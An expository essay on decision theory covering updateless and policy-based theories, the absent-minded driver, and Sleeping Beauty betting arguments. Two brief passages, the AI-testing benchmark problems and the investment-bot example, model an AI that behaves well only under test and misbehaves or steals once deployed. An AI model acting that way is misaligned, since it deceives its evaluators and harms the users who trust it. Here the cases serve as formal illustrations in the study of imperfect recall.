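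These calculations assume that a simulated person cares about the real one. A commenter on MacAskill's critique describes a narrower selfishness, in which Leo cares only about what happens to *this* Leo. If he is the simulation, he will vanish as soon as he chooses, so nothing he does matters to him. If he is real, Left burns him. He should therefore take Right. UDT can't represent this preference, because it assigns utilities to histories of the world, which don't mark anyone as "me". The commenter considers this a version of the bomb objection that works for humans, though an AI's designers could avoid giving it such values. Another reader replied that even a selfish Leo would want to bind himself to Left before opening his eyes, and was told that Leo hadn't in fact done so.

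### Putting an agent into a problem

Demski proposed in his comments that nobody should state a decision problem without specifying how agents get into it. *Coherent Care* develops this into a set of definitions. A *decision-point* consists of an agent's credences and utilities at a given moment, together with its available acts. A *decision procedure* is a function that takes a decision-point and returns an act. Philosophers often treat a single decision-point, such as Leo's when he sees the bomb, as the whole problem. For Demski, a decision problem is a function that takes a decision procedure as its input and returns a world and a utility. Along the way it may call the procedure several times, at different decision-points. The first transparent-box rule, for example, works like this:

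1. Call the procedure at "I see a full box" and record its answer.
2. Fill the large box if the answer is "leave the small one", with a 1 per cent chance of doing the opposite of what the answer requires.
3. Call the procedure again, this time with what is really in the box.
4. Pay out.

One can put any procedure into this function and work out what it earns. The *smoking lesion*, an old test case for EDT, is different. A lesion causes both cancer and a tendency to smoke, and smoking itself is harmless. Susan enjoys smoking and believes that smokers are more likely to have the lesion. A CDT agent in her place smokes, because abstaining wouldn't prevent cancer, while philosophers usually take EDT to recommend abstaining. But CDT agents smoke whether or not they have the lesion, so smoking isn't a sign of cancer among them. A CDT agent who knows this can't believe that the statistics about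 smokers apply to her.

Demski calls a problem *calibrated* for a procedure if the problem's credences match what happens when that procedure runs. He considers two versions. Under *observation calibration*, the credences after an observation must match the frequencies among worlds where the observation is true. Under *subjective-state calibration*, they must match the frequencies across all calls to the procedure in that state, including those the predictor makes only to find out what the agent would do.

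The smoking lesion fails both tests for a CDT agent. The transparent boxes pass the first, because in worlds where the large box is full, an agent who believes it is full is right. They fail the second for a procedure that takes both boxes, because it receives the call "I see a full box" in every run, and the box ends up empty in 99 runs out of 100. The problem would pass if the decision-point were "I see what looks like a full box", with an accurate credence that this is only the predictor's hypothetical. An agent who updates would then have the same doubt that led Nora to leave the small box.

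Subjective-state calibration thus favours updating, because it ensures that agents have the information they need to do well by updating. Observation calibration also allows problems in which a predictor considers what an agent would do in a situation that never arises, and in those problems the policy that is best by the prior earns the most on average. The bomb is one such problem. If the predictor were perfect, a Left-taker could never see a bomb, and Demski generally counts it in a procedure's favour when a bad situation can't arise for it. A critic therefore needs a predictor who sometimes fails, but once the critic specifies how often, Left is the better policy given those odds. MacAskill can accept that Left is the better policy, because he thinks that FDT and CDT evaluate different things and doesn't accept average performance as the measure of Leo's act.

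Demski admits that updateless choice has a drawback. No single procedure is best in every observation-calibrated problem, because the best policy depends on the problem's odds, which the procedure never receives as input, so the agent has to supply its own prior. An EDT agent needs only the decision-point, as does a CDT agent if the decision-point includes causal information.

### A policy as a physical cause

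MacAskill also objects to how FDT connects a choice with a prediction of it. In one of his examples, the predictor knows only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two. It isn't running anybody's algorithm, so an FDT agent apparently takes both boxes, although people who favour one box don't usually care how the predictor makes its predictions. He also doubts that there is any fact about which algorithm a machine is running. He imagines a foreign calculator that prints a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. Whether it performs the same calculation as ours depends on what the sign means in that country.

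Barnett, in a master's-level thesis at Oxford, avoids these difficulties by treating a policy as a physical thing with ordinary effects. *Policy-based causal decision theory* chooses the act a with the largest value of

Σ_o Cr(o | do(POLICY = "a in this problem")) U(o)

where o is an outcome and Cr is the agent's credence. POLICY stands for the earliest physical system that faithfully implements the agent's decision procedure, such as a program's original source code or a person's neurons. It causes both the act and the forecast. A CDT agent can use the same diagram of causes, but it intervenes on the act, which comes too late to influence the forecast. The theory is a form of updateless CDT and has the same trouble with forecasts based on older information, but it says when the policy came into existence.

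The agent doesn't condition on anything it observes between forming its policy and acting. It therefore leaves the small box even when it sees that the large one is full, and Leo takes Left for the same reason. Barnett accepts that the agent should also pay in counterfactual mugging, though he admits he knows of no compelling argument for doing so. He relies on Parfit's hitchhiker to show that ignoring an observation can be rational.

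| | CDT | EDT | FDT | Policy-based CDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large box visibly full | Takes both | Takes both | Leaves the small one | Leaves the small one |
| Bomb visible in Left | Right | Right | Left | Left |
| Smoking lesion | Smokes | Abstains, on the usual reading | Smokes | Smokes |

Under policy-based CDT, Susan should smoke because her policy doesn't cause the lesion. But the lesion influences whether she smokes, so Barnett worries that it might count as part of the system that implements her policy. He concedes that any line between the lesion and that system looks worryingly arbitrary.

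The theory differs from FDT when two agents reason alike without a common origin. Barnett imagines two students who each build an agent to play a prisoner's dilemma against the other's. If the students copied one algorithm from a whiteboard, the writing on the whiteboard is the policy that controls both agents, so they cooperate. If the students designed the same algorithm independently, neither agent's policy affects the other, so both defect, whereas FDT agents cooperate in both cases.

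This difference also matters in a case that Schwarz uses against FDT. A man knows that having a child would make him miserable, and he has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he might not exist, so FDT recommends that he have one. A reader objected that the father's choice can't have been the same, because the father's existence didn't depend on it. Schwarz replied that the son needs only some reason to believe that it was. Under policy-based CDT, the son can remain childless if his way of deciding originated in his own brain, because it then had no effect on his father. Leo's policy, however, did influence the predictor, so policy-based CDT still has him take the box with the bomb, even though it replaces FDT's logical link with a causal one.

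## The absent-minded driver: not knowing which turning one is at

Even if nobody predicts what the agent will do, the two standpoints can conflict when the agent faces the same decision twice without knowing which time this is, like the doctor who forgets on Tuesday that she saw the patient on Monday. *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, by the economists Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), introduced the best-known example.

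Oscar sits in a bar, planning his drive home. The highway has two turnings that look the same. The first leads to a dangerous district, which is worth 0 to him, and the second leads home, which is worth 4. If he passes both, he has to spend the night at a motel, which is worth 1. At a turning, he can't tell which one it is or remember whether he has already passed one. He knows this about himself and has no way to leave himself a reminder.

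Because the turnings look alike, Oscar's policy has to prescribe the same thing at both. Always exiting is worth 0 and always continuing is worth 1. He does better by tossing a fair coin at each turning, which is worth 1.25. In general, if he continues with probability p at each turning, he gets home with probability p(1 − p) and reaches the motel with probability p², so the plan is worth

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²

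The slope of this curve is 4 − 6p, so the best plan is to continue with probability 2/3, which gives an expected payoff of 4/3. A driver with a good memory would gain nothing by randomising. Piccione and Rubinstein show that randomising can beat every fixed plan only if the agent may return to a situation it can't distinguish from an earlier one. Randomising is the only way Oscar can do different things at the two turnings.

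### Second thoughts on the road

Oscar sets off and comes to a turning, as he knew he would. He reaches the first turning on every trip and the second on two trips in three, so three out of every five turnings he sees are first turnings. He therefore has a credence of 3/5 that this is the first.

Now he reconsiders his plan. If he continues with probability p from here on, he can expect

3/5 × (4p − 3p²) + 2/5 × (4 − 3p)

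where 4 − 3p is the value of being at the second turning. Keeping to p = 2/3 is worth 1.6, but the best value of p is now 1/3, which is worth 1.8. Oscar wants to exit more often than he planned, although his tastes are the same and nothing unexpected has happened. If he had chosen 1/3 in the bar, the trip would have been worth only 1.

He cannot settle on 1/3 either. A driver who continues with probability 1/3 reaches the second turning only a third of the time, so his credence that he is at the first should be 3/4. The best value of p is then 1/2, which changes the credence again. According to Piccione and Rubinstein, the only plan that a driver reasoning in this way would keep is p = 4/9, with a credence of 9/13 in the first turning. Its expected payoff, calculated in the bar, is only about 1.19, less than the best plan's, so nobody would choose it there.

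If Oscar has no coin, the best plan he can make in the bar is to continue at both turnings. Given that plan, when he reaches a turning he has a credence of 1/2 that it is the first and 1/2 that it is the second, so exiting seems to be worth 2 and continuing only 1. But if he is a driver who exits, he would never reach the second turning, so this must be the first and he should continue.

### What the driver controls

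Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, denied that there was any inconsistency. They argued that a driver at one turning decides only what to do there. He should treat what he does at the other turning as given, though he knows that he will reason there in the same way. Suppose Oscar expects to continue with probability 2/3 at the other turning. Exiting is then worth

3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 1.6

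If he continues, he either goes on to the second turning, which is worth 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 4 = 2, or passes it now and gets the motel. Continuing is therefore worth

3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 1.6

Exiting and continuing are equally good, so Oscar has no reason to depart from his plan. If he expected to continue more than 2/3 of the time at the other turning, exiting would be better, and if he expected to continue less often, continuing would be better, so only 2/3 is stable. *Remarks on the absentminded driver* (2003) similarly concludes that the driver's evaluation of his strategy changes on the road, but that this gives him no serious reason to abandon it.

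The calculation that led to 1/3 applied Oscar's new plan to the turning ahead of him but took his credences from the old plan. This makes sense only if he can change his mind once and have the change last. In *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), a reply to several critics, Piccione and Rubinstein insist that some agents can do this. Their example is an officer who can't describe a battlefield to his gunners but can still order them to fire. They also ask why Oscar should regard a change of mind as a single event that doesn't affect what he will do when he is in exactly the same position again.

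In another example from Piccione and Rubinstein, a program decides for Oscar, the driver, at each turning, and continues with probability 2/3. Before it acts, Oscar can replace it with a program that will continue with probability 1/3 from then on. If he expects to have declined any earlier chance to switch, switching is worth 1.8 and keeping the program is worth 1.6. Piccione and Rubinstein think that, intuitively, a rational driver would keep a program that computes rational behaviour, and they take Oscar's wish to replace it as a sign that the model is ambiguous.

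But the offer changes the problem, because it lets a choice at the first turning affect the second. If Oscar accepts with probability r whenever he gets the offer, the trip is worth 4/3 + r/3 − 2r²/3 as judged in the bar. This value is highest at r = 1/4, where it equals 1.375. So if Oscar knows about the offer while he is in the bar, he will plan to accept it a quarter of the time. When he reaches a turning, accepting and declining are worth the same to him, so he can keep to his plan. He would disagree with the plan only if he had made it without considering the offer.

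Gilboa (1997), in *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox*, proposes avoiding the difficulty by never letting one decision point represent two moments on the same trip. He models the driver as two agents who don't control each other and are equally likely to act first. Piccione and Rubinstein object that this game has a solution in which one agent always exits and the other always continues, for an average payoff of 2. Oscar can't use this solution because he has no way to give his two selves different instructions.

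### Thirding and halfing

Oscar's credence of 3/5 came from counting turnings. He was following a rule called *thirding*, under which an agent's credence that it is in a given position is proportional to the number of times it can expect to be there. The main alternative is *halfing*. A halfer rules out every complete course of events in which the observation never occurs, rescales the prior probabilities of the rest to sum to 1, and divides each one equally among the moments at which the observation occurs. The names come from a puzzle in which experimenters toss a fair coin to decide whether to wake a forgetful sleeper once or twice. On waking, a thirder has a credence of 1/3 that the toss came up for one waking, and a halfer has a credence of 1/2.

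If Oscar continues with probability 2/3, he exits at the first turning on a third of his trips and sees both turnings on the rest. A halfer assigns credence 1/3 to being on a short trip and 2/3 to being on a long one, then splits the 2/3 equally between the two turnings. His credence that he is at the first turning is therefore 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3, compared with a thirder's 3/5.

This small difference matters to a causal theorist. If Oscar has credence 2/3 that he is at the first turning, exiting is worth 4/3 and continuing is worth 5/3, so he would abandon the plan. The only plan he could keep is to continue with probability about 0.74.

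An evidential theorist instead treats the probability he chooses now as evidence that he uses the same probability at the other turning. If he is a halfer, seeing a turning doesn't change his credences about how the trip will end, since he sees one on every trip. He therefore gets the same formula as he did at the bar, 4p − 3p², and still chooses 2/3. If he is a thirder, he gives double weight to trips on which he sees both turnings, and his formula becomes 2(4p − 3p²)/(1 + p), which is highest when p is about 0.53.

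| | Thirding | Halfing |
|---|---|---|
| **CDT** | Continues with probability 2/3; worth 1.333 in the bar | Continues with probability 0.74; worth 1.316 |
| **EDT** | Continues with probability 0.53; worth 1.275 | Continues with probability 2/3; worth 1.333 |

So neither rule for credences suits both theories. Piccione and Rubinstein had no firm view on which rule was correct, though they noted that a halfer can be led into accepting losing bets.

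Thirding also has an odd consequence. In the bar, Oscar would consider 4/3 a fair price for giving up the trip. At a turning, he values the trip at 1.6 and would refuse 4/3, even though he was certain that he would reach a turning. Aumann, Hart and Perry's *The Forgetful Passenger* (1997) shows how a similar change can be reasonable. At each stop, a passenger may buy a $30 ticket that pays $100 if he ends up at a particular destination. At the first stop, his chance of reaching it is 1/4, so a ticket loses $5 on average. Half of all trips go on to a second stop, where the chance is 1/2 and a ticket gains $20 on average. A passenger who can't tell the stops apart makes an average profit of $5 per trip by buying whenever he can. At the start he would have refused a single ticket, because buying one ticket then is a different deal from buying one at every stop.

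### Why the best plan survives

A short calculation shows why thirding suits a causal theorist. Oscar's expected number of visits is 1 for the first turning and p for the second. If one adds up the advantage of continuing over exiting with these weights, the total is

(4 − 3p) + p × (1 − 4) = 4 − 6p

This is the slope of the curve he used in the bar. Dividing it by 1 + p turns the weights into a thirder's credences but doesn't change the slope's sign. At the best plan the slope is zero, so the acts are equally good.

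The same holds in general. Making an act slightly more likely changes a policy's value by the sum of the act's effects on every occasion when the agent might perform it. Thirding weights those occasions in the same way. Piccione and Rubinstein proved that a causal theorist who is a thirder never has a reason to depart from the ex ante optimal policy on one occasion if she expects to follow it on all the others. Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023) related both successful pairings in the table to ways of maximising a polynomial such as 4p − 3p².

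For EDT with halfing, a policy is acceptable if the agent can't raise its ex ante value by changing what it prescribes for one observation, wherever that observation occurs. Berker, Tewolde and colleagues (2024) report in *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* that every ex ante optimal policy is acceptable to EDT, and every policy acceptable to EDT is acceptable to CDT, but neither converse holds.

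Some acceptable policies are very bad. Suppose that Oscar's first turning is worth 1, his second is worth 0 and the motel is worth 4. He should always continue. But if he expects to exit at every turning, he must be at the first, and if he continued he would exit at the second and get nothing. A causal theorist therefore exits and gets 1. Continuing with probability 1/8 is also acceptable for a causal theorist who is a thirder, because exiting and continuing then seem equally good to him. That policy is worth about 0.94, less than any other.

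An evidential theorist avoids this trap, because continuing now is good evidence that he will continue at the next turning. But he can still be trapped when there are two observations. In the coin game that UDT 1.0 could lose, with prizes of $10 and $20 for matching answers, an evidential theorist who treats his answer to the other result as given can accept "$10 either way". The theorems show that an agent at the located standpoint can keep to the best policy if it expects to follow it, but not that it would ever come to expect this.

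### Predictors as extra turnings

A predictor that simulates the agent creates the same uncertainty as a second turning. Neal relied on this uncertainty to argue that even a causal theorist should take one box in Newcomb's problem if the predictor is nearly perfect. If she has a credence of 1/2 that she is the simulation, her expected gain from taking one box is

0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500

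Cooper and colleagues ask how far this reasoning extends. They begin with a predictor that is right 75 per cent of the time. One can model it as tossing a fair coin. On heads it decides at random whether to fill the box, and on tails it decides by simulating the chooser. A thirder then has a credence of 1/3 that she is the simulation, and a halfer has a credence of 1/4. Both take one box, which is also the better policy, with an expected payoff of $750,000 against $251,000 for taking both.

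The choice of rule matters only when the predictor is barely better than chance. In a model of this kind, a causal theorist who is a thirder starts taking one box once the predictor's accuracy passes 50.05 per cent, the point at which one-boxing becomes the better policy. A halfer starts at about 50.1 per cent.

A harder case concerns Dorothea and her twin, Theodora, who have robbed a bank. The police ask Dorothea once to testify against her sister. They ask Theodora twice, and a drug makes her forget the first time. Dorothea gets 3 if neither twin ever testifies, 5 if only she does, 0 if only Theodora does and 2 if both do. If Dorothea stays silent with probability p, she thinks that Theodora stays silent on each occasion with probability

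1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³

Theodora would behave exactly this way if she ran three simulations of Dorothea each time, then followed the majority with probability 5/6 and did the opposite otherwise. Dorothea can therefore suppose there are six simulated Dorotheas and one real one, so her credence that she is real is 1/7. As a causal theorist, she can then accept three policies: always testifying, staying silent about 36 per cent of the time, and staying silent about 88 per cent of the time. The last is the best of all possible policies, worth about 2.19, and staying silent 36 per cent of the time is the worst, worth about 1.68.

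### The conditions, and where they fail

Cooper and colleagues work out when such beliefs exist. They consider how the behaviour of a predictor or twin varies with the agent's own probabilities.

- If the relationship is a polynomial that one can write with no negative coefficients, some finite number of simulations reproduces it exactly.
- If it is continuous, simulations can approximate it as closely as one likes. Some sequence of policies acceptable in the approximations approaches the best policies for the real problem.
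- If it is differentiable, meaning that it has a well-defined slope everywhere, the agent doesn't need to imagine simulations at all. It can give more credence to being the parts of the world that respond more strongly to small changes in its policy.

With an exact simulation model or a differentiable relationship, CDT permits the ex ante optimal policy. Cooper and colleagues also assume that different copies randomise independently, and show that they need this assumption. For example, suppose that in the original problem Oscar can toss only one coin, in the bar, and must follow it at both turnings. His best policy is always to continue, which is worth 1. A causal theorist who is a thirder then has a credence of 1/2 in being at each turning and prefers to exit, which has an expected payoff of 2.

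Discontinuous problems are worse. Cooper and colleagues prove that in at least one of them, no reasonable self-locating beliefs make the best policy acceptable to CDT. They call beliefs reasonable if the agent gives some credence to being each exact copy of itself that might exist, gives none to situations that its policy rules out, and believes that its taking an action makes a copy more likely to do the same.

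A version of Newcomb's problem with two predictors shows how this can happen. The opaque box holds $1,000,000 unless both predictors refuse to fill it. Each predictor agrees to fill it if the chooser is certain to take one box, and refuses if there is any chance she will take both. Taking one box for certain is worth $1,000,000, and every other policy is worth at most $1,000. Suppose she expects to take one box and wonders whether she is one of the predictors' simulations. If she is, her choice makes no difference, because the other predictor will fill the box anyway. If she is real, taking both boxes gains her $1,000. She can justify taking one box only if she thinks one predictor may be simulating her after the other has refused, which never happens under her policy.

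Even where suitable beliefs exist, one may doubt that a causal theorist should hold them. Cooper and colleagues suggest that an agent might still identify with anything that is sure to act as the agent does, even if the predictor doesn't run simulations. This is plausible for a detailed model of the agent's thinking but much less so for a genetic test, since someone deciding which boxes to take has little reason to suspect that she is the result of a test.

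### Finding the best policy

Finding the best policy in Oscar's problem takes one line of algebra, but larger problems can have thousands of unknown probabilities. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* explains that choosing a policy for a forgetful agent is equivalent to maximising a polynomial, and that any polynomial with suitably bounded variables can arise this way. That is why finding the best policy is NP-hard. It is much easier to find a policy that satisfies CDT, at least approximately. A computer can start with any policy and keep adjusting the probabilities in the direction that raises the expected payoff, until no small change raises it further.

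To see how well this works in practice, the paper introduces 61 test problems. Some model the testing of an AI system that can't distinguish a test from real use. In a simple example, the system gets 10 for misbehaving in real use, 1 for behaving well in real use, and nothing if it ever misbehaves in a test. The tester runs a test with probability 4/5, runs another with probability 4/5 if the system passes, and then deploys it. The system's best policy is to behave well about 55 per cent of the time, which is worth about 2.43. Always misbehaving is worth only 2, but CDT allows it because behaving well now is worth only 1.8 if the system expects to misbehave later.

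Other problems resemble a game of Battleship in which the player forgets every shot that missed. They model a program that looks for suitable medical volunteers and must delete what it learned about the unsuitable ones. The remaining problems are random.

The paper compares Gurobi, a commercial program that searches for the best policy, with several methods that only look for policies acceptable to CDT. One family of these methods, *regret matching*, keeps a running total of how much better each act would have done than the policy in use, and chooses acts in proportion to their positive totals. A variant, RM+, resets negative totals to zero. The table shows how often four of the methods finished and how often they matched the highest value any method found.

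| Method | Finished | Matched the highest value |
|---|---|---|
| Gurobi | 27.9% | 36.1% |
| Gradient descent | 72.1% | 44.3% |
| AMSGrad, an adaptive form of gradient descent | 98.4% | 60.7% |
| RM+ | 90.2% | 70.5% |

In a testing problem with about 13,000 positions, Gurobi took over four minutes and RM+ took one second, and both found a policy worth 10.38. With four million positions, RM+ took seven minutes and gradient descent took 45, and both reached the same value. But in one random problem, Gurobi found a policy worth 0.69 within its four-hour limit, while none of the faster methods got above 0.65. The paper also constructs a case in which gradient descent and regret matching both stop at policies that are arbitrarily bad compared with the best one.

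### When forgetting helps

If Oscar could remember, he would get home every time, for a value of 4 instead of 4/3. Berker and colleagues call the ratio of these two values, here 3, the *value of recall*, and show that it is NP-hard to calculate even with a single player. With several players, perfect recall can leave everyone worse off. In their example, Alice tries out an investment bot before trusting it with her money. A bot that can't tell the trial from real use has reason to behave honestly in both, so she trusts it. A bot with perfect recall would behave honestly during the trial and then steal the money. Alice foresees this and doesn't give it her money, so both lose the gains they could have shared.

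Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2024) study how hard it is to compute solutions to games of this kind. Wittbrodt's *Bargaining with Absentmindedness* (2026) applies the rule of Aumann and colleagues to negotiations with a deadline. One side makes offers, and the other can't tell how many rounds remain. A respondent who knew how many rounds remained would accept a poor offer in the last one, so the proposer could insist on her own terms from the start. A forgetful respondent can credibly refuse, because as far as he knows there is time for a better offer. Wittbrodt shows that in equilibrium the forgetful respondent behaves like someone who committed beforehand to accepting poor offers with a fixed probability. This can win him concessions, but in some equilibria he rejects the final offer too, and there is no deal.

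## Sleeping Beauty's bets: counting one decision twice

The terms "thirding" and "halfing" come from the Sleeping Beauty problem. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her only on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, give her a drug that makes her forget waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. Beauty knows these rules, but when she wakes, she can't tell which day it is. Her credence in heads is then 1/3 if she is a thirder and 1/2 if she is a halfer.

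Of the four kinds of driver in the last section, the evidential thirder did worst. If Beauty is an evidential thirder, a bookie can guarantee that she loses money. DiGiovanni's *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* adapts the following bets from the philosopher Rachael Briggs. The bookie offers one bet on Sunday and the other each time Beauty wakes. The small sum ε, say ten cents, makes the bets more attractive.

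| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday bet | 15 + 2ε | −15 + ε |
| Bet at each waking | −20 + ε | 5 + ε |
| Total if Beauty accepts every bet | −5 + 3ε | −5 + 3ε |

The total for tails includes the waking bet twice. On Sunday, the first bet is worth 1.5ε on average, so Beauty takes it whatever theory she holds. Suppose she is a thirder and an evidential theorist. When she wakes, she has a credence of 2/3 in tails, and she knows that after tails she gives the same answer on both days. Accepting is therefore worth

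1/3 × (−20 + ε) + 2/3 × 2 × (5 + ε) = 5ε/3

With ε at ten cents, she expects to gain about 17 cents, so she accepts, and she ends up $4.70 poorer however the coin landed. Philosophers call a set of bets a *Dutch book* if the agent accepts each one and together they guarantee a loss. Even if she realises on Sunday that she will accept the later bets, she still takes the Sunday bet, because it adds 1.5ε to her expected total.

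### Where the extra 2 comes from

The two wakings after tails enter her calculation twice. A thirder's credence in tails is twice her credence in heads because tails brings two wakings, and then the evidential theorist doubles the winnings for the same reason. Someone choosing a policy on Sunday would double them only once:

1/2 × (−20 + ε) + 1/2 × 2 × (5 + ε) = −5 + 1.5ε

So the waking bet is a bad one by itself. It would lose about $20 on heads and win about $10 on tails, an average loss of $5. The Sunday bet is nearly fair, so it only spreads that loss evenly over the two outcomes.

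The table shows how each kind of Beauty values the waking bet. The last column gives the amount, ignoring ε, that she would need to win at each tails waking to risk losing $20 if the coin lands heads.

| | Value of the waking bet | Win needed at each tails waking |
|---|---|---|
| CDT with thirding | −3.33 + ε | $10 |
| CDT with halfing | −7.50 + ε | $20 |
| EDT with thirding | 1.67ε | $5 |
| EDT with halfing | −5 + 1.5ε | $10 |
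| Policy chosen by the prior | −5 + 1.5ε | $10 |

The causal halfer is right to refuse this bet, but she would also refuse one that won $15 at each tails waking, even though it is worth $5 on average. A bookie can also exploit her with a pair of bets that the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock devised, described in Conitzer (2015), *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*. The Sunday bet loses $15 on heads and wins $15 on tails. The waking bet, offered each time she wakes, wins $10 on heads and loses $10 on tails. A causal halfer thinks both are fair, so she will take them for a few extra cents, and she loses about $5 however the coin lands. An evidential halfer refuses the waking bet because she counts the tails loss on both days. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026) defends halfing on these grounds and argues that CDT is the wrong theory for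 Beauty's problem.

Briggs proved that causal thirders and evidential halfers are both safe from Dutch books, as long as Beauty has the same information at every waking. Conitzer explains that, from a causal thirder's point of view, the evidential halfer makes two mistakes that cancel exactly in the original problem. She counts the effects of one act several times within a world, and she fails to give extra weight to worlds in which she wakes more often.

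A Dutch book is a fair test only if the bookie knows no more than Beauty does. Hitchcock also describes bets that cost a thirder $5 for certain, but they work only if someone makes sure she gets the second offer on Monday and never on Tuesday. If Beauty knew about that arrangement, she could infer from the offer that it was Monday, and she would decline. The bets in the tables don't require anyone to know the day, so the bookie could take the same drug, sleep and wake alongside her, and still profit.

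### What betting can prove about beliefs

The theorems about the absent-minded driver showed that an agent could keep to the best policy, but not that it would reach that policy. Conitzer (2015), in *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?*, closes this gap for what he calls *additive games*. In these games, Beauty's payoffs from separate wakings add up, and nothing she does changes how often she wakes or what she sees later, so she doesn't need to guess what she does on the other day. Conitzer proves that a causal thirder always gets the highest ex ante payoff in these games.

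An evidential thirder can choose the worse policy. Suppose that pressing the left button wins $5 at a heads waking, and pressing the right button wins $2 at each tails waking. Always pressing left is worth $2.50 on average, and always pressing right is worth $2. The causal thirder counts only what the current press would win, so she compares $5/3 with $4/3 and presses left. The evidential thirder counts the winnings from both tails wakings, so she compares $5/3 with $8/3 and presses right.

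Conitzer warns against inferring which beliefs are correct from which ones pay best, so the fact that thirding pays for causal theorists may not show that they should be thirders. His example is a game with no coin, in which Beauty wakes on three days. She gets $200 if she never presses the right-hand button, $300 if she presses it once, nothing if she presses it twice and $100 if she presses it three times. If she is a causal theorist who expects her other two choices to match each other, she gains $100 by pressing right whether the other two are both presses or both not. She therefore presses right every time and gets $100, when she could have had $200 by never pressing it. Her credence of 1/3 in each day is beyond dispute, and she does worse because she has no way to coordinate her choices across the three days.

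### The same reversal without a drug

Psy-Kosh, a LessWrong contributor, described a case in which nobody forgets anything. Ten people want to raise money for a charity, VillageReach. An organiser puts them in separate rooms and tosses a fair coin. On heads, he makes one of them, chosen at random, a "decider", and on tails he makes nine of them deciders. He tells each person only whether she is a decider. Each decider then says "yea" or "nay".

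| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| All deciders say "yea" | $100 | $1,000 |
| All deciders say "nay" | $700 | $700 |
| Deciders disagree | – | $0 |

If the ten could agree on a plan beforehand, they would choose "nay", which raises $700 for certain, over "yea", which raises $550 on average. Then Miriam learns that she is a decider. That was nine times as likely on tails as on heads, so her credence in tails rises to 9/10. "Yea" now seems to be worth

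0.9 × $1,000 + 0.1 × $100 = $910

and she changes her mind. So does every other decider. The charity gets $550 on average, although all ten knew beforehand that at least one of them would hear this news and that it would have this effect on anyone who heard it.

Miriam's 9/10 is sound, and she should use it if somebody offers her a private bet on the coin. The mistake is that on tails nine people each take credit for the whole donation, when their credences in tails are already higher because there are nine of them. If Miriam claims only a ninth of the donation on tails, "yea" is worth $110 to her and "nay" $140, the same ratio as $550 to $700.

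A causal theorist doesn't take credit for the other deciders' answers, but this game isn't additive, because disagreement pays nothing. If she expects the others to say "nay", switching to "yea" lowers the expected donation from $700 to $10. If she expects them to say "yea", answering "nay" gives an expected donation of only $70, so she should say "yea" too. Her reasoning therefore supports whichever plan she expects the others to follow, even if it is the worse one.

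Psy-Kosh's problem was meant to avoid *anthropic* reasoning, which treats one's own existence or position as evidence. A commenter in *Has anyone solved Psy-kosh's non-anthropic problem?* objects that, for decision theory's purposes, someone with no decision to make might as well be dead. The commenter adds that, mathematically, the coin flip could just as well create nine copies of one person. The commenter seems right about the structure, and this means that Beauty's problem doesn't depend on the drug.

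Suppose instead that the organiser pays the full amount to each decider personally, and each cares only about their own money. Before hearing anything, Miriam has a 5 per cent chance of being the only decider and a 45 per cent chance of being one of nine. A policy of "yea" is worth 0.05 × $100 + 0.45 × $1,000, or $455, and a policy of "nay" is worth 0.5 × $700, or $350. She should plan to say "yea" and still say it when she becomes a decider. Her plan and her action no longer conflict, although the coin, the rooms and her credences are the same as before.

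### Deciding without a credence in heads

Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, builds a theory on this dependence without asking what credence Beauty should have when she wakes. He uses only what thirders and halfers already agree on: the coin is fair, the two Beauties after tails decide alike, and each cares about certain things.

In his example, Beauty can buy a coupon at each waking that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. If all her profits go to one cause, then on Sunday she values a policy of buying at price x at

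1/2 × 2 × (1 − x) − 1/2 × x = 1 − 1.5x

so she wants to buy at anything below 67p. If she cares about the average welfare of her waking selves, the 2 disappears and her limit is 50p. These are the prices a causal thirder and a causal halfer would pay for a single coupon, but Armstrong gets them from her aims.

To introduce selfishness, he imagines that the experimenters create one person if the coin lands heads and two if it lands tails. The two possible people are Beauty and Snow White, and each is equally likely to be the one created on heads. How much a selfish Beauty pays depends on whom she counts as herself.

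| What Beauty cares about | Highest price |
|---|---|
| A shared cause, or the total welfare of all copies | 67p |
| The average welfare of all copies | 50p |
| Herself, and nobody in a world that contains only Snow White | 67p |
| Herself, including whichever copy exists on heads | 50p |

None of them would accept the waking bet that ruined the evidential thirder, since she accepts it only by doubling twice.

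There is no Sunday in this version, so no earlier self could have made a plan. Armstrong argues that this shouldn't matter. If the original Beauty lost her memories from before Monday, she would have no reason to pay to recover them before deciding about the coupon. He concludes that people who face the same choices and consequences should make the same decision, whether or not anyone existed beforehand to commit them to it.

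For people who are not exact copies, Armstrong introduces *linkings*. A linking restricts the combinations of choices that two agents might make, and it is self-confirming if the agents make it true by believing it. For example, if two players in a prisoner's dilemma both believe that they will choose alike, both cooperate and the belief comes true. A shared belief that they will choose differently is not self-confirming, because it leads both to defect. An agent that follows *anthropic decision theory* accepts any self-confirming linking with others who would do the same, then maximises expected utility given that linking and the ordinary probabilities of the coin.

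Armstrong regards this as the anthropic version of UDT and FDT. He claims following it brings certain gains, but does not claim it is the ideal theory. It is also incomplete, because agents who differ may disagree about how to divide the gains from cooperation. He assumes they have some way to settle this.

### In defence of updating

Beauty may still want to know how likely it is that the coin landed heads. DiGiovanni thinks there are good reasons to answer as a thirder would, and that the Dutch book doesn't undermine them.

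If Beauty can bind herself on Sunday, she has nothing yet to update on and can see that the two bets together lose money, so she commits to taking only the first. If she can't, she wakes up already holding the Sunday bet, so she is not choosing a sure loss when she accepts the second. Accepting it makes her about $20 worse off if the coin landed heads and $10 better off if it landed tails, which is a slightly favourable gamble given her credences and her view of what her choice settles.

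One objection is that a belief has no practical role if the person who holds it would commit not to act on it. DiGiovanni answers that EDT ranks only the options that a commitment leaves open. A Beauty who has made no commitment does act on her credences.

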